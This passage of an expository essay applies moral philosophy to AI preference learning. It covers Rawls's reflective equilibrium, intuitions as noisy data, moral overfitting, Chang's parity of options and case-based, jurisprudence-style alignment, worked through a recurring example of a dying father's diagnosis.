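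Hardly any of the judgments researchers have collected about kidney patients would pass Rawls's test, because the patients were fictional and the answers to the hard pairs were unstable. The case of the dying father would fail too. Rawls wanted to find principles in the cases people are sure about, then use them to settle the others. Choosing the most informative comparisons is nearly the opposite approach, since those tend to be close calls. Rawls's method relies on dependable judgments, but many different rules can fit them. For example, the weighing rule and the priority rule for kidneys both fitted the same four decisions.

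Fitting the considered judgments is only the first of Rawls's tests for a set of principles. Competent judges must also be willing to accept the principles after open discussion. The principles should produce acceptable answers in cases that people currently find difficult. And when the principles conflict with a considered judgment, judges should sometimes give up the judgment. For example, people often blame someone for a characteristic that person could not have changed, but withdraw the blame when someone else points out that it is unfair. Rawls thinks it helps to find an explanation for the mistaken judgment, such as a false belief or a bias, though he doesn't insist on one.

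Rawls later called the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments until they fit each other reflective equilibrium. This adjustment can be small, removing only a few irregularities from the person's existing views. Rawls was more interested in a version in which the person considers every plausible rival view and the arguments for it, although nobody can complete that task. He contrasted moral theory with astronomy because people who see the principle behind their judgments may decide to judge differently, while planets don't change course to suit an attractive theory.

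Suppose the annotator in the case of the dying father starts with the principle that patients should always hear the truth, which supports answer A. She is even more certain that a doctor shouldn't force a prognosis on someone who has refused to hear it, so she changes the principle to "Patients should hear as much of the truth as they want." The new principle conflicts with her judgment that the family may keep the news from him. She imagines her own family doing this to her, finds that she would object, and gives up that judgment. She now prefers answer B, provided that the daughter goes on to tell her father whatever he asks to know. She has revised one principle and given up one judgment, each time keeping whatever she was more confident about.

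A developer could ask annotators to do something similar by showing them two of their answers that conflict and asking which one they would change. That would take much longer than collecting another pair of clicks, and any principle the developer suggested might influence the annotators.

### Moral judgments as noisy data

Reflective equilibrium leaves open how much a principle should count against a judgment that contradicts it. Beckstead (2013), in a doctoral thesis on ethics, answers by treating moral intuitions as measurements that contain errors. He credits Robin Hanson with noticing the similarity between moral philosophy and curve fitting.

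A scientist can always find a complicated curve that passes through every point in a set of measurements. Such a curve usually predicts new points badly because it fits the errors as well as the pattern. A straight line that narrowly misses most of the points may predict better. How closely the curve should fit the points depends on how much error the scientist expects. If the measurements are perfect, one miss is enough to reject a curve. If the instrument displays "6" whatever it measures, the data are worthless and the scientist can rely only on prior beliefs.

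Bayesian reasoning makes this precise. Suppose a simple principle for the dying father seems four times as likely to be right as a more complicated one that adds an exception. People then consider a case, and their intuition fits the complicated principle but contradicts the simple one. If intuitions of this kind are right with probability q, the new odds in favour of the simple principle are

4 × (1 − q) / q

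If q is 0.9, the odds are 0.44 to 1, so the simple principle has a 31% chance of being right. If q is 0.6, the odds are 2.7 to 1, so its chance is 73%. The principle is therefore still more likely to be right than wrong after the counterexample, unless intuitions are very reliable.

More counterexamples would lower the simple principle's chance of being correct only if their errors were independent. Ten independent intuitions, each 60% reliable, would reduce that chance to about 6%. If all ten came from the same bias, they would count as one, and the principle's chance would stay at 73%. Beckstead compares this to finding north with a shaky compass. Averaging many readings works if the needle is as likely to err to the left as to the right, but not if it tends to return to one wrong direction. He concludes that ten variations on one thought experiment are not much stronger evidence than the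 original, but that counterexamples of several different kinds are a serious problem for a theory.

A single counterexample can still be decisive. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average well-being. It therefore implies that adding many people who suffer slightly less would improve a world where everyone suffers terribly. People who found the theory attractive were mostly thinking about good lives, and almost everyone is confident that adding miserable lives is bad. Beckstead thinks this is a strong reason to reject the theory.

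The studies of repeated answers give only a minimum for the error rate. If one of two answers is right and a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, they are wrong at least 14% of the time, and 86% of the time if their usual answer is the wrong one. A person who always gives the same answer could be wrong every time. Beckstead thinks moral errors are common and that many people share the same ones. He cites the long history of confident support for practices such as slavery, psychological research on bias, and deep inconsistencies among people's strongest convictions. His argument gives more weight to whatever else makes a theory plausible, such as simplicity, and not to intuitions about general principles, which he also considers unreliable.

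In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers warns philosophers against trying to accommodate every intuition. Her example is Immanuel Kant, who held that people must treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means, but also defended the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers suggests that we can see the second claim as an extra parameter that makes Kant's theory fit the prejudices of his time. With that addition, the theory would also justify other inequalities between men and women. An AI constitution could overfit in the same way if developers added an exception whenever annotators disliked a result.

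Scientists have ways to detect overfitting, such as testing a finished model on data they held back, but Powers doubts that these methods work as well in ethics. A developer can run this test on recorded choices, but it shows only whether the model predicts people's judgments, including their prejudices. Nobody can check an answer to a trolley problem the way a forecaster can check a prediction against the weather. Comparing several models doesn't help much either, since they mostly agree on easy cases and disagree on the hard ones. Powers therefore recommends being more selective about which cases a theory has to fit. She sees little use in a rule to fit only correct intuitions, because that amounts to telling people to get better at ethics.

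Both philosophers assume there are moral truths for intuitions to get right or wrong. A developer may instead want to learn what a group of people value. Simplicity is less helpful for that, because there's no reason to expect people's values to be simple. A preference for short lists of principles then acts as a normative assumption, and may remove exceptions that people would insist on keeping.

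### Disputes about the starting point

A common objection to Rawls's method is that choosing competent judges already requires moral views. Rawls replies that he looks for traits that help people to know things in general, such as intelligence, knowledge and an open mind. He contrasts this with ideologies that reserve moral insight for one race or class. His reply works well for factual knowledge, but less well for the requirement to give everyone's interests the same care as one's own, which people who put family loyalty first may reject. They might also think the dying father's family is entitled to decide for him, and choosing a panel for its impartiality could exclude that view before the discussion started.

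Requiring stable agreement has a similar drawback. In a society where nearly all respected judges accepted slavery, this requirement would have kept their judgments and discarded those of the few who objected. Rawls's fourth test allows a principle to overturn even a widely shared judgment, so the mistake can be corrected, but only if someone proposes the principle and others find it more convincing than what they already believe.

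The philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer accused Rawls of subjectivism, and Singer also accused him of relativism. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil replies that Rawls relies only on judgments that competent judges share, not on intuitions as such. O'Neil argues that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires a rational way of justifying principles, and that any such procedure has to appeal to a consensus at some point. This is a reasonable defence of the method's starting point, but it helps less with hard cases, where there is no consensus.

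A developer has to filter judgments, or a person who scores the same greeting 10 and 100 will count as much as everyone else. It seems safer to filter by the conditions in which people judged, such as whether they had enough time and information, than by what they concluded. The developer can also repeat the analysis with a different filter. If the resulting principles change a great deal, the developer was making some of the moral decisions by choosing the filter.

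Another objection is that reflection may lead to more than one equilibrium. Two people might both believe that patients should decide for themselves and that families should protect their members. If one first considers a patient who learned too late that his family had hidden his diagnosis, and the other first considers a patient who fell into despair after a blunt prognosis, they may weaken different principles and reach different but equally coherent views. Rawls acknowledged that both the initial judgments and the course of reflection might affect the result. The order of cases has been found to change philosophers' judgments, so this problem may arise in practice.

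Several equilibria could still agree on most cases. A developer could have people consider the same cases and principles in different orders and compare their conclusions. Agreement would be a reason for more confidence, though a shared bias could also produce it. Where the conclusions differed, reflection alone wouldn't have settled the case, and the developer could let users choose or have the system explain each view.

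### Options on a par

In some hard cases, there may be no better option for reflection to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

Her main evidence is the small-improvement test. Suppose someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better. If the two were equally good, a slightly more fragrant tea that tastes better than the original would also taste better than the coffee. But the person may reasonably judge that it doesn't, in which case the coffee and the original tea were not equally good.

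Some philosophers conclude that such options can't be compared at all. Chang disagrees. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible painter. If the painter improved in tiny steps until he was as creative as Michelangelo, it seems unlikely that any one step would make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Critics can reply that arguments from tiny steps are unreliable. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing enough of them does. Another view is that "better" is vague, so it may be indeterminate which option is better.

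Whichever account is right, the pattern is a problem for reward learning. Suppose annotators split evenly between answers A and B. A developer adds a helpful sentence to A, and annotators prefer the new version, A+, to the original 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A and B have equal rewards and A+ is ahead of A by 2, so annotators should also choose A+ over B 88% of the time. If they do so only 55% of the time, the log odds around the cycle are

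2.0 + 0 − 0.2 = 1.8

This isn't zero, so no reward function fits the choices.

Failing the small-improvement test doesn't prove that two options are on a par. Annotators may have overlooked the extra sentence when they compared A+ with B, which could produce the same figures. Pointing out the improvement would prevent this. Ignorance is another possible cause. Someone choosing between two sealed envelopes, each with an unknown amount up to $1,000, would hardly be swayed by an extra dollar in one of them, even though one envelope probably contains more than the other. In the case of the dying father, the annotator may be undecided because she doesn't know how he would react. If she would still be undecided after finding out, parity becomes a more likely explanation.

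#### Forced choices and "undecided"

A forced choice hides all of this. The annotator has to pick an answer, and an even split then looks like a tie. A system that maximises the learned reward will break a tie on the smallest advantage. It might always advise the daughter to be frank because that answer had a slightly warmer opening sentence. If the answers are on a par, either may be acceptable, but the daughter would never learn of the serious alternative.

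An "undecided" button would help only if the developer knew what people meant by pressing it. People may think the answers are equally good, want more information, or be unable to decide even with all the facts. Some will press it to save effort. Separate buttons for these reasons would be more informative. The developer could also slightly improve one answer and ask again. If the person now prefers the improved answer, the original pair was probably a tie.

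Treating every "undecided" as a tie creates contradictions. If A ties with B, and B ties with A+, then A must tie with A+, yet people prefer A+. This may be one reason why workers judged fewer groups of three search results consistently when they could call a tie. Another may be that people can't detect very small differences, so several unnoticeable differences can add up to a noticeable one.

The developer could instead keep a range of reward functions and call one answer better only if every function in the range scores it higher. Suppose answer A scores 8 for honesty and 3 for gentleness, answer B scores 4 and 7, and the annotator's other choices show only that she gives honesty between 40% and 60% of the weight. B scores higher overall if honesty gets 40% and A scores higher if it gets 60%, so the developer would not call either answer better.

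| | Honesty weighted 40% | Honesty weighted 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| A, with both scores raised by 0.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| A, with both scores raised by 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 5.8 | 5.2 |

At every weight, the small improvement makes A better than it was, but only the large improvement settles the choice between A and B. This reproduces the pattern Chang describes, although she might not accept it as an account of what parity is.

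How a system should handle an undecided case depends on the decision. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* suggests an impartial but arbitrary method, such as drawing the highest card, when several people have equal claims to something that can't be divided. This could be a fair way to allocate a kidney, and it might remain fair when patients are on a par, even if one has a trivial advantage. But a random answer wouldn't help the daughter much. Chang thinks a person can resolve such a choice by committing to one option and making it part of who they are. A chatbot can't make that commitment for her, but it can explain what each option would express and leave the choice to her.

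### Precedents and reasons

Courts sometimes have to decide hard cases without first agreeing on a complete set of principles, so they use earlier decisions as guides. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes that AI developers learn from this practice. A judge looks for earlier cases that resemble the new one, works out what rule they support, and applies it. If several rules fit, the judge chooses between them using values such as fairness. She then gives her reasons, which later judges can use.

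The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who disagree about fundamental values can often agree on an outcome and a narrow reason for it. In the case of the dying father, one person may care about his autonomy and another only about sparing him distress. Both might accept that the daughter should find out what he wants to know, because he has begun to ask questions. That agreement could guide similar cases even if they never settled their deeper dispute.

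Researchers at the University of Washington, with funding from OpenAI, have proposed building a collection of such cases for AI systems. They took questions from sources such as an online legal advice forum. One question was about legal strategy for a mobile game company. Experts discussed several possible AI responses, from a warning about content policy to a specific answer, and explained what would change their preference, such as learning that many of the game's players were children. A language model then varied these features to produce new versions of each case, and members of the public judged the responses. When *Alignment as Jurisprudence* described the proposal, nobody had yet used the collection to train a model.

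Decided cases are expected to make a model's behavior more predictable. If a developer tells a model to be "fair", the model has to rely on whatever its training data suggest the word means. A set of decided cases shows what people meant by it. If the public's verdict changes when a user turns 18 and nothing else changes, the model can learn that the user's age matters.

But any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so cases alone can't show which similarities matter. For a woman deciding whether to tell her adult son about a genetic test, the dying father is a good precedent if the relevant feature is the patient's wish to know, but a poor one if it is how little time he has left. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects to having experts choose the relevant features, because that narrows the options before the public has a say. It proposes that people choose principles themselves,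 judge cases that a model generates to test those principles, and explain their verdicts. When people who started from different principles reach the same verdict on a case, that case becomes a fixed point for judging later ones.

#### Consistency and early mistakes

Precedent makes decisions consistent whether or not the first one was right. Suppose the first panel to consider a type of case has a 60% chance of deciding correctly. If its decision binds later panels, all similar cases get the same treatment, but there is a 40% chance that every decision is wrong. If a new panel with the same reliability decides each case, about 60% of the decisions will be right, but two identical cases will get the same answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). On average, the two systems make equally many mistakes, but precedent concentrates them in particular types of case, so the same kind of person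 may lose every time.

Waiting before a decision becomes binding reduces this risk. If 11 panels decide independently and the majority view becomes the precedent, it will be right 75% of the time. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* mentions a similar doctrine in civil law countries, under which decisions gain force as precedents only after a long series of similar rulings. As with Beckstead's compass, waiting wouldn't correct a bias that all the panels shared.

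Courts can also reverse themselves. In 1919 the US Supreme Court allowed the government to restrict speech that posed a "clear and present danger", and in 1969 it replaced that test with one that requires "imminent lawless action". Legislatures can also pass new laws to override a court's interpretation of an earlier law. A collection of cases for AI would need similar procedures, but they would be harder to use because deleting a bad case wouldn't remove its influence from a model that had already learned from it. The developer would have to train the model again.

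Public involvement could provide some of this oversight. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) proposes a plan that includes "AI courts" and a constitution, written with citizens' help, for training all frontier models in their jurisdiction. Abiri also warns that even when the principles are clear, the process that leads a model to a particular answer often remains hidden. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so they can't serve the same role as a judge's opinion unless someone tests whether the model's decisions in other cases follow from them.

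Written reasons from human judges would help with the question that Keswani and colleagues raise. If a later panel disagrees with an earlier decision, it has to say whether the facts differ, whether the first panel overlooked something, or whether it rejects the first panel's view of what matters. Suppose the first panel wrote that the dying father's family could keep the news from him because he had never asked about his illness. If the record shows that he had asked, the decision rested on a factual error, and the developer can discard it without deciding whether families should ever be allowed to withhold such news. If he hadn't asked and the later panel still disagrees, the dispute is about values, and the developer has to compare the panels' arguments.
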